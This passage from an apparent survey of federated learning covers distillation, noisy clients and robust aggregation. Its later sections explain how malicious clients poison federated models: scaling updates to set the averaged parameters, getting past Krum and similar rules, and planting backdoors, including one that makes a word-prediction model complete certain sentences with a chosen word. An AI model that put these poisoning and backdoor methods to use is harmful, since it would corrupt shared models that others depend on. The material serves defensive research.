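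Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. Their teachers trained with label smoothing produced better students on ImageNet and on a set of bird photographs. On the birds, smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 79.9% to 81.5% and its ResNet-18 student's from 77.1% to 78.4%. In their image experiments, the students mostly learned from the teacher's outputs alone, without the correct labels, and more accurate teachers generally produced better students. This fits the algebra, since a student without labels has no way to correct its teacher's mistakes.

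The results of Mason-Williams and colleagues also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 student scored 68.0% alone, 68.4% with the best uniform target and 70.3% with the ResNet50 teacher, so the teacher's knowledge clearly mattered. Their Tiny-ImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so at temperature 1 its outputs on those images were probably close to the ordinary labels and added little information.

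They also found that when students did become more like their teachers, agreement usually grew most on the inputs that the teacher got wrong. This may be partly because two good models already agree on most of the inputs the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to grow there. Still, a student can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge.

### Large and small models in federated learning

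These experiments gave the teacher and the student the same data. In federated learning, a large model may also have trained on examples that the small model has not, so the small model could learn more from it. Federated experiments that isolate the benefit are harder to find.

The best-known candidate uses parameter averaging. *HeteroFL* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2020) cuts small networks out of a large one. If a layer of the large network is a 4 × 4 table of parameters, a client with a small model might train only the 2 × 2 block in the upper left corner. The server averages each parameter over the clients that hold it, so all clients contribute to the 4 parameters in the corner, but only those with large models contribute to the other 12.

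Diao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with an IID split and used networks of five sizes. The smallest had about 38,000 parameters and the largest 9.6 million.

| Networks in training | Accuracy of the largest network in the group |
|---|---|
| All smallest (38,000) | 77.09 |
| Half smallest, half 604,000 | 86.88 |
| Half smallest, half 2.4 million | 89.10 |
| Half smallest, half 9.6 million | 90.29 |
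| All 9.6 million | 91.19 |

The first row is a weak-only control. The 13-point gain over it doesn't establish a catfish effect, because the weak clients used the largest network in the group for the test, which is about 250 times the size of the small one. The clients also drew a new size at random every round, so there was no fixed group of weak clients. The result is useful for a phone that can run a large model but can't train it. To show that the small network itself had improved, Diao and colleagues would have had to test the small block after mixed training and compare it with the 77.09%.

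When each client had at most two of the ten classes, the gain was much smaller. The shared model scored 54.16% with only the smallest networks, 59.11% with the half-and-half mixture of smallest and largest, and 56.88% with only the largest. Size was no longer the main limit, since the mixture scored higher than the largest networks alone.

*No One Left Behind* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues against this way of cutting up a network. The paper's objection is that the same block of parameters may behave differently in a narrow network and a wide one, so averaging the blocks does not pass on what the large model has learned. Its method, InclusiveFL, makes the small models shallower instead. Weak, medium and strong clients train versions of a text network with 4, 8 and 12 layers. The server averages the updates within each group, then averages the lower layers across the groups that have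 them. Each version's top layer and classifier are averaged only within its group.

InclusiveFL then adds a step that transfers updates from larger models to smaller ones. The top layer of the 4-layer model has to do the work of several layers in the 8-layer model, so the server averages the recent updates to those layers and mixes the result into the update of the small model's top layer. It does the same from the 12-layer model to the 8-layer one. Liu and colleagues call this momentum distillation, but the clients exchange no predictions and need no public data. Unlike the weak clients in HeteroFL, those in InclusiveFL have their own small model that could benefit from the large ones. The benefit could come through the shared lower layers or through the distillation step, and setting the weight of that step to zero would separate the two effects.

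In later work, weak models also teach a stronger one. In FedOL, a method from *Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models* (2025), the clients send their predictions on unlabelled public data, and the server uses them to train a model larger than any of theirs. Yuan and colleagues' reversed experiments also used weak models as teachers, but FedOL's student has no correct labels to learn from. FedOL therefore keeps refining the combined predictions as the server's model improves.

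### When the teacher is too far ahead

WRN-28-10 has 11 times as many parameters as MobileNet, which benefited from its strength, and 73 times as many as ResNet-32, which did not. This could be an example of the capacity gap, which *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) defines as the observation that distillation may work less well when the teacher is far more capable than the student. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) traces this observation to experiments from 2019.

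*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) measured the gap in language models. As the teacher grew, the student imitated it less and less closely, as measured by the KL divergence between them. A better teacher still produced a better student up to a point, after which the student got worse.

There are several ideas about why a very large teacher may teach a small student poorly. Tang and colleagues suggest that the teacher may be equally confident about all its training images, so the student can no longer tell the easy ones from the hard ones. Or an image that is easy for the teacher may still be too hard for the student. *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) attributes the problem to the student's capacity, because a large model may represent relationships between classes that are too complex for a small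 one to learn unless they are simplified first.

One remedy is a teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size that learns from the large model and then teaches the small one. Another is to start with an easy teacher and move to stronger ones as the student improves, an approach that *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) develops further. Mutual learning does something similar without a schedule, because both networks start untrained and improve together. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-32 reached 69.48% accuracy with a finished WRN-28-10 as a fixed teacher and 70.73% when the two trained together. This comparison may understate the benefit of a fixed teacher, though, because Tang and colleagues' student gained 3.4 points from one on the same dataset, at a temperature of 5.

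The gap does not always appear. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, MobileNetV2 did best with the most accurate teacher. Shen, Liu and colleagues found that students on ImageNet improved as their teachers did, within the limits of the student's size. How much stronger than its student a teacher can usefully be seems to depend on the networks and training settings.

In Federated Mutual Learning, the shared model is the weak clients' teacher, so its size determines the gap between teacher and student. A larger shared model would be less of a bottleneck than LeNet5, but the weakest clients might find it harder to learn from.

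## How much does a poorly trained client harm the others?

Shen, Jia and colleagues claimed that a badly trained model has little effect on the other clients, but they published no measurements. Later researchers usually give wrong labels or damaged pictures to a large share of the clients, rarely to just one, and measure the effect on the shared model. All the clients in these experiments are honest, meaning they train normally on whatever data they have.

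### How a weak client enters the average

Under parameter averaging, every client starts each round from the shared parameters, so an honest client can't carry a bad model into the next round and can only send a poor update. That update shifts the mean by the client's weight times the distance between its parameters and the mean of the others. In the earlier example, client C had a weight of 0.1 and returned 5.0, while the other two averaged 2.07, so C shifted the mean by 0.1 × 2.93, or about 0.29.

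A client that trains too little mostly slows the others down. Suppose ten clients with equal weights start from 0. Nine of them train and return 1, and the tenth does nothing and returns 0. The mean is 0.9 instead of 1, and all ten start the next round from 0.9.

A client with little data sends a less reliable update, but FedAvg also gives it less weight. If the clients' errors are independent and client k's has variance σ²/n_k, the variance of the weighted mean is

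Σ (n_k / n)² · σ²/n_k = σ²/n

If the data are IID, weighting clients by dataset size gives the averaged estimate the same variance as pooling their data. With 600, 300 and 100 examples, that variance is σ²/1,000, where σ² is the variance of an estimate from one example. With equal weights it would be σ²/600, and the smallest client would account for two thirds of it. Small clients are therefore a bigger concern for Federated Mutual Learning, which uses the plain mean. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, similarly argue that uneven sizes are not a serious problem when the data are IID and the server knows the sizes. Their experiments changed the size of all 100 clients' datasets at once, so they don't isolate the effect of one small client.

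Wrong labels can do more damage, because they push the parameters in the wrong direction. If a client replaces a fraction ρ of its labels with classes drawn at random, its expected loss is the same as under label smoothing with λ = ρ. When ten clients have equally many examples and one has half its labels replaced, the overall rate is only 5%. On average, random errors make the shared model less certain but leave the correct class as the most probable. However, a network can memorise individual wrong labels, and systematic errors, such as labelling every cat a dog, don't average out.

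### Wrong labels and noisy pictures

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, then corrupted 30 or 50 of them. FedAvg reached 73.59% with no corruption. The other results are means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Corrupted clients | Labels shuffled | Every picture given the same label | Noise added to pixels |
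|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.17 ± 1.81 | 65.01 ± 2.38 | 73.75 ± 0.49 |
| 50% | 47.00 ± 7.51 | 51.75 ± 7.75 | 73.61 ± 0.53 |

Noisy pixels did no measurable harm here, even when half the clients had them, while shuffled labels lowered accuracy by up to 27 points. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that Li and colleagues split by writer, noisy pixels at half the clients did lower accuracy, from 82.12% to 78.27%. Shuffled labels lowered it to 39.69%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so some runs went far worse than others.

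A corrupted client hurts the group in two ways, by sending a bad update and by failing to contribute a good one. Li and colleagues' remedy helps to separate these. Each client reports the shared model's loss on its own training data, and the server gives client i the weight

(n_i / N) · max(0, 1 + N·(L̄ − L_i)/c)

L_i is the client's loss, and c is a constant that the researchers choose. N is the total number of examples held by the clients that keep a positive weight, and L̄ is those clients' average loss. Suppose three clients have 1,000 examples each and losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 2.5, and c is 3,000. The weights are then 0.53, 0.47 and 0, so the server ignores the third client.

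With shuffled labels at half the clients, this method reached 69.66%. Losing half the clients' useful data lowered the score by about four points, and averaging in their bad updates lowered FedAvg's score by another 23. The comparison slightly favors the method, because Li and colleagues used a very large c for clean data and a small one for corrupted data, and a real server would not know which to use. They also concede that the method will give less weight to clients whose data are merely hard to learn, as well as to corrupted ones.

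In *FedSIR*, Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how bad a client's labels have to be before the others are better off without it. They split CIFAR-10 among ten clients, used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and gave some clients random wrong labels. They then ran FedAvg with the noisy clients, without them, and with correct labels everywhere. "Uneven" refers to how much the mix of classes differs between clients.

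| FedAvg accuracy | 7 noisy clients, slightly uneven | 7 noisy clients, more uneven | 5 noisy clients, very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy clients kept, 30% wrong labels | 84.61 | 83.14 | 73.67 |
| 50% wrong | 82.23 | 80.78 | 71.92 |
| 70% wrong | 78.94 | 71.63 | 73.21 |
| 90% wrong | 40.90 | 40.24 | 68.90 |
| Noisy clients dropped | 82.23 | 78.70 | 76.91 |
| All ten clients clean | 88.27 | 86.81 | 76.34 |

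(The paper's text and its table of results disagree about which split had five noisy clients. The figures above follow the table.)

Keeping seven noisy clients out of ten was better than dropping them until about half their labels were wrong. Clients with 30% wrong labels were still well worth keeping. Accuracy collapsed when 90% of their labels were wrong, and the label-smoothing argument does not explain why. If the ten clients are equally large, 63% of all labels are then wrong, but the correct label is still at least five times as common as any particular wrong one. A likely reason for the collapse is that the models memorised the wrong labels.

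In the very uneven split, dropping the noisy clients gave better results at every noise level. But adding five clean clients didn't help in that split either. All ten together scored 76.34%, and the first five alone scored 76.91%. The noisy clients had almost nothing to add, so the comparison could only show the harm they did.

The type of error matters as well as the amount. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 methods with 100 clients and scored them by F1, which counts both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 100. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of random labels rose steadily from none at the first client to 80% at the last, an average of 40%, and FedAvg scored 54.15. Another experiment used labels from paid human annotators. Again 40% of the labels were wrong and the data was split among clients about as unevenly, but FedAvg scored 83.42. People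 tend to confuse classes that look alike, which may do less harm than random errors. The human errors were also spread over all the clients, while the random ones were concentrated in some of them. The experiments don't show which of these differences accounts for the 29-point gap.

Trying to protect the shared model from weak clients can make it worse. Some of the methods in *FNBench* replace the mean with a rule designed to resist malicious clients. One of these, Krum, which keeps a single client's model and discards the rest, scored 34.10 with up to 40% random labels, while FedAvg scored 73.38. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) reports that FedAvg fell from 70.21 to 41.87 on CIFAR-10 under label noise, the second-smallest fall among the methods it compared.

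A server that excludes clients with low scores also risks losing good ones. Tsai and colleagues propose scoring each client by testing its model on data held by the server. Clients with wrong labels and clients with an unusual mix of classes both score badly, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish between them. In one experiment, they gave 10 of their 100 clients pictures from only two, four or seven of the ten classes, all correctly labelled. Excluding these clients made the shared model less accurate. In a separate experiment, 80 of the 100 clients had systematic label errors, and excluding those clients made the shared model more accurate.

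### Removing one client

None of these experiments measures the effect of an individual client. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, defined a client's influence as the change in the shared parameters when training runs without that client from the start. Calculating this exactly would mean repeating the whole training once for every client, so they estimate it round by round:

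influence after round t ≈ M_t · (influence after round t − 1) + (mean without the client − mean with it)

The last term covers the current round and is zero if the client didn't take part. For client C in the earlier example, it is 2.07 − 2.36, or −0.29. The first term covers the effect of earlier rounds. Because of C, the other clients started this round from different parameters, and M_t describes how much of that difference remains after their local training.

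With one parameter, each local step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss. If ηh is 0.1 and each client takes five steps, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the difference remains. A shift of 0.29 would shrink to 0.17 after one round without C. The other clients therefore gradually undo a bad update if the loss is bowl-shaped. Neural networks' losses are not bowl-shaped, so the estimated difference can grow from round to round. Xue and colleagues drop the first term for any layer where this happens.

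Xue and colleagues then removed the clients with the worst estimated influence partway through training. With 1,000 clients and a simple classifier, removing the worst 30% raised accuracy from 53.86% to 55.66%. With 100 clients and a neural network, removing the worst five raised it from 76.10% to 76.50%. These gains are small and may be slightly inflated, because they used test data to decide which clients to remove. Removing the most valuable clients lowered accuracy by much more than these gains. Among clients whose data differ but are not deliberately corrupted, the least useful ones seem to do little harm, which is roughly what Shen, Jia and colleagues claimed for their own method.

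### Accuracy can drop with no weak client at all

The new shared model often does worse on a client's data than the model that client just sent in. Averaging alone can cause this, even when the other clients' models are good. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is the input itself. Client A has u = 2 and v = 0.5, and client B has u = 0.5 and v = 2. Both networks are correct, since uv = 1. The averages are u = 1.25 and v = 1.25, so the averaged network multiplies its input by about 1.56 instead of 1.

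Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, looked for this effect in real networks. They gave each client 500 training images in its own visual style, trained with FedAvg for 50 rounds, and tested the models on each client's data just before and after averaging. Accuracy on both training and test images dropped after averaging in every network design they tried, then recovered as the clients resumed training.

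They trace the drop to two changes inside the network. A trained network turns images of the same class into internal features that become more similar with each layer. Averaging makes these features less similar, and this effect builds up from layer to layer. The final layer, which turns features into class scores, also no longer matches the features it receives, much as u and v no longer match in the example.

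The drop is usually temporary, but differences between clients' data can leave a lasting gap. *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Villegas-Ch, 2026) trained a model to detect abnormal behaviour in connected industrial and medical devices. When trained on pooled data, the model found 99.3% of the anomalies. When trained with FedAvg, it found 53.0% overall and only 29.0% among the medical devices. The FedAvg model still almost always gave anomalies higher scores than normal behaviour, so it had learned the distinction, but its threshold for flagging anomalies was wrong. A hospital in such a project could reasonably conclude that joining had harmed it, although no other client had trained badly.

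### When clients exchange predictions

Clients that exchange predictions keep their own parameters, so averaging can't break their networks in this way, but a client can still learn its peers' mistakes. Fang, Ye and Du (2025), in *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients*, tested this with four clients that each had a different network and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The clients first trained alone for 40 passes. In each of the 40 exchange rounds that followed, every client trained to match the others' predictions on 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs and then trained again on its own data.

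Fang and colleagues damaged none, half or all of each client's photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts, but left the labels correct. The accuracies below are on undamaged test photographs:

| Photographs damaged | Method | ResNet10 | ResNet12 | ShuffleNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alone | 82.63 | 82.57 | 68.58 | 78.14 |
| | Everyone learns from everyone | 81.18 | 81.29 | 71.46 | 80.50 |
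| | Learn only from better peers | 83.89 | 83.21 | 75.89 | 81.91 |
| Half | Alone | 68.75 | 68.46 | 57.14 | 57.41 |
| | Everyone learns from everyone | 61.37 | 63.71 | 56.08 | 59.34 |
| | Learn only from better peers | 80.19 | 82.58 | 74.09 | 79.67 |
| All | Alone | 65.58 | 67.01 | 56.00 | 57.11 |
| | Everyone learns from everyone | 62.02 | 62.24 | 58.51 | 59.84 |
| | Learn only from better peers | 79.07 | 80.37 | 71.69 | 79.47 |

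With undamaged photographs, exchange narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest clients. The two weakest gained 2.9 and 2.4 points, and the two strongest lost 1.5 and 1.3. With half the photographs damaged, the two strongest lost 7.4 and 4.8 points, and only MobileNetV2 gained. The harm did not keep growing as more photographs were damaged, since ResNet10 lost 3.6 points when all of them were. The paper does not report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

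These experiments show that a strong client can lose accuracy by learning from weaker ones, and that the loss depends on the method of exchange. In Fang and colleagues' version of FedMD, where clients learn from the average scores, the two strongest clients gained slightly with undamaged data, reaching 82.86% and 83.06%. With half the photographs damaged, they fell to 64.25% and 65.30%. With KT-pFL, which learns how much each client should take from each of the others, they reached 74.68% and 75.85% on the same damaged data. Because the damage affected every client's data, the experiments don't show what one bad client does to three good ones.

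Fang and colleagues' remedy is one-way learning. In every round, the clients' models take a test on labelled photographs, and each client learns only from peers that score at least as well as it does. If client p has peers q, its loss in the exchange step is

Σ M_pq · KL(q's predictions ‖ p's predictions)

where M_pq is 1 if q's accuracy is equal or higher and 0 otherwise. This requires a shared set of labelled photographs, which clients may not have. Fang and colleagues used part of the test set, so the final accuracies are not fully independent of the choice of peers.

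One-way learning gives much better results than two-way exchange, but it is hard to see how learning from better peers could produce all of the gain. The leading client in each round has no better peer, so it trains only on its own data. Yet with half the photographs damaged, the best client reached 82.58% with one-way learning, while no client scored above 68.75% when training alone. The same network reached about 82.58% when training alone on undamaged photographs.

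Fang and colleagues say the improvement comes from one-way learning, which keeps low-quality information from spreading. This could explain why the strong clients avoid the drop from 68.75% to 61.37%, but not why they score more than ten points higher than they did alone. ResNet10 and ResNet12 started almost level and may have taken turns leading, so that each could learn from the other. Longer training on their own data may also have helped, although the clients in two-way exchange had this extra training too. A control group with the same local training and no exchange would show how much of the gain comes from learning from peers.

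### Why did bad teachers help in other experiments?

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, poorly trained teachers still improved their students. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues' experiment, in which strong clients performed worse, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

Yuan and colleagues' student models always had the correct labels, but Fang and colleagues' exchange step, like FedMD's, uses no labels. A client can therefore correct errors it picked up in the exchange only afterwards, when it trains on its own photographs, and in the damaged settings those photographs are harder to learn from.

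The images differ too. Yuan and colleagues' teacher and student used images from the classes they were learning. The public photographs in the exchange come from CIFAR-100, while the clients' models can predict only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A model shown a rose has to divide its probability among classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. None of these is correct, so the predictions reflect each network's biases as much as what it has learned. Fang and colleagues regard unrelated public data as an advantage because such data are easy to obtain, and the weak clients did learn something from them when the private photographs were undamaged.

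Finally, Yuan and colleagues used one teacher at a time, while each client in two-way exchange has three. Training to reduce the sum of the three KL divergences is the same as training towards the average of the three peers' predictions, because the sum is smallest when the client's predictions match that average. The strongest client's target therefore consists entirely of weaker models' predictions. If only one of the three peers were bad, it would supply a third of the target, or a hundredth in a group of 101 clients.

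## How much damage can a malicious client do when parameters are averaged?

An honest client, however weak, starts from the shared parameters and trains, so it can move them only so far. A malicious client doesn't have to train at all. In the earlier three-client example, A and B contribute 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 1.86 to the mean, and client C has a weight of only 0.1. To make the mean 10, C sends

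(10 − 1.86) / 0.1 = 81.4

and the server computes 1.86 + 8.14 = 10.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result. Suppose the server combines the clients' updates V_i using any fixed, non-zero weights λ_i. A single malicious client, numbered n, can then make the result equal any list of numbers U by sending

V_n = (U − Σ λ_i · V_i) / λ_n

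where the sum runs over the other clients. Giving the client less weight doesn't help, because it can send larger numbers to compensate.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows what the other clients will send, but a guess works nearly as well late in training, when honest clients barely change the parameters they receive. If C guesses that A and B will both return 2.0, it sends 82, and the mean is 10.06.

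A server could reject absurd values like 82, but moderate ones also do damage. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues divided the MNIST digits among 40 machines and changed every label y to 9 − y on two of them. The two machines then trained normally, so their updates were not extreme. The accuracy of a simple classifier still fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

### Rules that replace the mean

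Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for a parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. In the experiment with the changed labels, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

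Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, compares whole updates instead. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) With n clients, of which up to f may be malicious, the server takes three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

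The score leaves out distant updates because otherwise some malicious clients could send extreme updates to shift the centre of the group, and another could place its own update at the new centre. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' work.

Suppose four honest clients return 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, with a mean of 2.15, and a fifth client is malicious. All five have equal weight, and f is 1.

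| Rule | Fifth client sends 81.4 | Fifth client sends 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 18.00 | 2.19 |
| Median | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| Krum | 2.00 | 2.35 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | 2.15 | 2.11 |

All four robust rules handle the value 81.4 well. Its Krum score is about 12,500, while the honest scores are between 0.05 and 0.34. The value 2.35 is harder to handle because it lies among the honest ones. Its score is 0.045, just below the score of 0.05 for the honest value 2.0, so Krum selects the malicious update. Multi-Krum includes it in the average and discards the honest 2.5 as the outlier. This attack can't move the result far, but a real model has many thousands of parameters, and the attacker can shift all of them in every round.

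### What the guarantees cover

Yin and colleagues' guarantees assume IID data. Let m be the number of clients, n the number of examples each one holds, and α the share of malicious clients. For a bowl-shaped loss, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the trimmed mean ends up within

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

of the best parameters, and no algorithm can guarantee a better dependence on these three numbers. The α term is the damage from malicious clients, and the other is ordinary sampling error. They are equal when α = 1/√m, which means 10% of 100 clients but only 1% of 10,000. Adding clients without changing the malicious share therefore reduces the sampling error but not the damage.

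Both rules can tolerate any malicious share below one half, under certain conditions. The trimmed mean needs β to be at least α, so using it requires a known upper limit on the number of malicious clients. The median doesn't require such a limit, but its error bound has an extra 1/n term, which matters when each client has little data.

The proofs fit large neural networks poorly. One condition of the median's guarantee is that, with d parameters, √(d · log(…) / (m(1 − α))) is less than one half. McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading network has 199,210 parameters, so meeting this condition would take more than 800,000 clients even if all were honest. The median may well work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that, under weaker assumptions about the honest updates, the worst-case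 error of both rules is larger than the best achievable by a factor of √d, or about 446 for the same network.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total, so it allows up to 48 malicious clients in 100. It also assumes that the honest updates are IID and not too noisy. With 10 malicious clients in 100, the true gradient must be at least about 21 times as long as the typical error in one client's update. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good solution, so this noise condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

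For Multi-Krum, they sketched a proof for a slower version that runs Krum m times and left the usual version as an open problem. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum anyway. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the missing proof, which holds whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious. They measure a rule by the largest value that an attacker can give to the ratio

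(distance from the rule's output to the honest mean)² / (variance of the honest updates)

For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the formulas put this worst-case ratio between 0.50 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with m = 90, and between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum. Taking square roots of the upper limits, Multi-Krum's output is never more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the honest mean, and Krum's is never more than about 2.6. Because the two ranges overlap, the formulas don't show which rule has the better worst case, although experiments generally favour Multi-Krum. No rule can get the ratio below f / (n − 2f), which is 0.125 here. All these limits scale with the spread of the honest updates, so an attacker can do more damage when the data are heterogeneous.

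### How attacks adapted

The early theory was about attackers who stop a model from learning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who instead plants a backdoor, for instance to make the model complete certain sentences with a chosen word. The attacker trains a model that does both this and the normal task accurately, then scales up its update, much as client C did, so that the average is close to the attacker's own model.

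In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. When attackers only poisoned their training data, it took 400 of them to get the same result. A single attacker selected in one round could raise the backdoor's accuracy to 100%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. Later honest training can gradually remove the backdoor, but an attacker who controlled fewer than 1% of the participants could keep it in place.

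They also identify two problems with the defences. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Krum also made their attack more effective, because it keeps a single client's update whole, and if that update is the attacker's, no honest updates dilute the backdoor.

Other researchers designed attacks to get past a particular defence. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential example by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong (2020). The attacker in that example estimates which way the honest clients are moving the parameters and pushes the opposite way, but only as far as the server's rule will still accept. The 2.35 in the example above relies on the same weakness, since a rule that tolerates differences between honest clients also accepts malicious updates within that range. Later attacks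 search for the most harmful update that the rule will accept.

Attackers can also send honest updates in some rounds to gain trust and poisoned ones in others, as *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The share of malicious updates can then change from round to round, whereas most defences assume it is fixed and fairly small. The defence in *EnCAgg* uses a few clients known to be honest as a reference, which is easier to arrange among hospitals than among anonymous phones.

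The share of malicious clients in a round also fluctuates when attackers behave consistently, because the server samples clients at random. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, about 7% of rounds will contain three or more malicious clients. A server that has set f to 2 loses its guarantee in those rounds.

### Attackers who do not coordinate, and backdoors in pieces

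Most attacks on robust rules assume that the malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) drops this assumption. Each attacker works alone and uses only what is on its own device, including the shared models received in earlier rounds. It estimates from these how large a harmful change it can make without standing out. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks across six datasets. A server with some trusted data of its own could reduce the damage, but they object that this goes against the purpose of federated learning.

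In a distributed backdoor attack, malicious clients divide a trigger among themselves. Each trains on one piece, such as part of a small mark on a picture, and the finished model responds to the whole mark. Earlier papers reported that splitting the trigger made backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) noted in *SoK* that these papers had compared several attackers, each holding a piece of the trigger, with one attacker holding all of it, so the extra attackers could have explained the difference. They separated the two effects in 875 training runs, mostly with 100 clients, ten of which the server sampled each round. Going from one attacker to four or more raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, rather than giving each the whole trigger,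 changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, in which attackers send scaled-up updates one after another. After 100 rounds of honest training, the backdoor from four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger kept 8.5 points more of its success than the one from a single attacker, which matches the original claim. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger had a larger advantage, 22.8 points. One attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four who used the whole trigger. In these experiments, the number of malicious updates in the average mattered most.

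Splitting the trigger matters to a defender in one respect, because models trained on pieces often respond to a single piece. In these models, the best piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A defender who tests only the full trigger could therefore miss that a single piece also works.

Published results on backdoors need some caution. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) re-implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences and found coding errors in several of the original implementations. One attack became much less effective once they corrected its code. In another paper, a mistake had weakened the defence under test, and a third paper used the same data to train the backdoor and to measure its success.

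### How many clients can an attacker control?

Attack papers usually assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients, often around 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need to control 250 million phones.

They put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't. To reach even these shares, an attacker has to buy or infect the phones, avoid detection, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They say a team that could do all this might instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud for profit. An insider at the app's maker who could corrupt a tenth of the phones could probably corrupt the server too.

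At their own figure of about $25 for a cheap phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost over $6 billion. But the same percentage costs far less in a smaller system. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 8 attackers out of 80,000 are also 0.01%, and eight phones would cost $200. The limit is therefore most convincing for the very largest systems.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their own, stronger attacks at these low rates. Their most realistic experiment used FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 50 in each of 500 rounds. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy with the plain mean fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under 0.1% data poisoning and to 73.4% under 0.01% model poisoning. The results section gives different figures, with accuracy starting at 82.3% and falling by about 5 points under data poisoning and 2 under model poisoning.

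Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice, because most rounds include no malicious client. This overstates its robustness, since they recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server would pick one about 2.5 times during training. They acknowledge that a single malicious update stops the model from learning further, so the figures partly reflect how good the model was before the first one. The risk also rises with the number of clients per round. With 5,000 phones per round, which they give as the upper end for deployed systems, about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client.

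Their case for simple defences is stronger. In norm bounding, the server measures how far each client has moved from the shared parameters and shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ. If the shared parameter was 2.0 and τ is 0.5, client C's 81.4 counts as 2.5, and the weighted mean is 2.11 instead of 10. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of the clients malicious. When 0.1% of clients poisoned their models for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding and did not fall under the other two rules. Norm bounding also takes about as much computation as the plain mean, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in the round.

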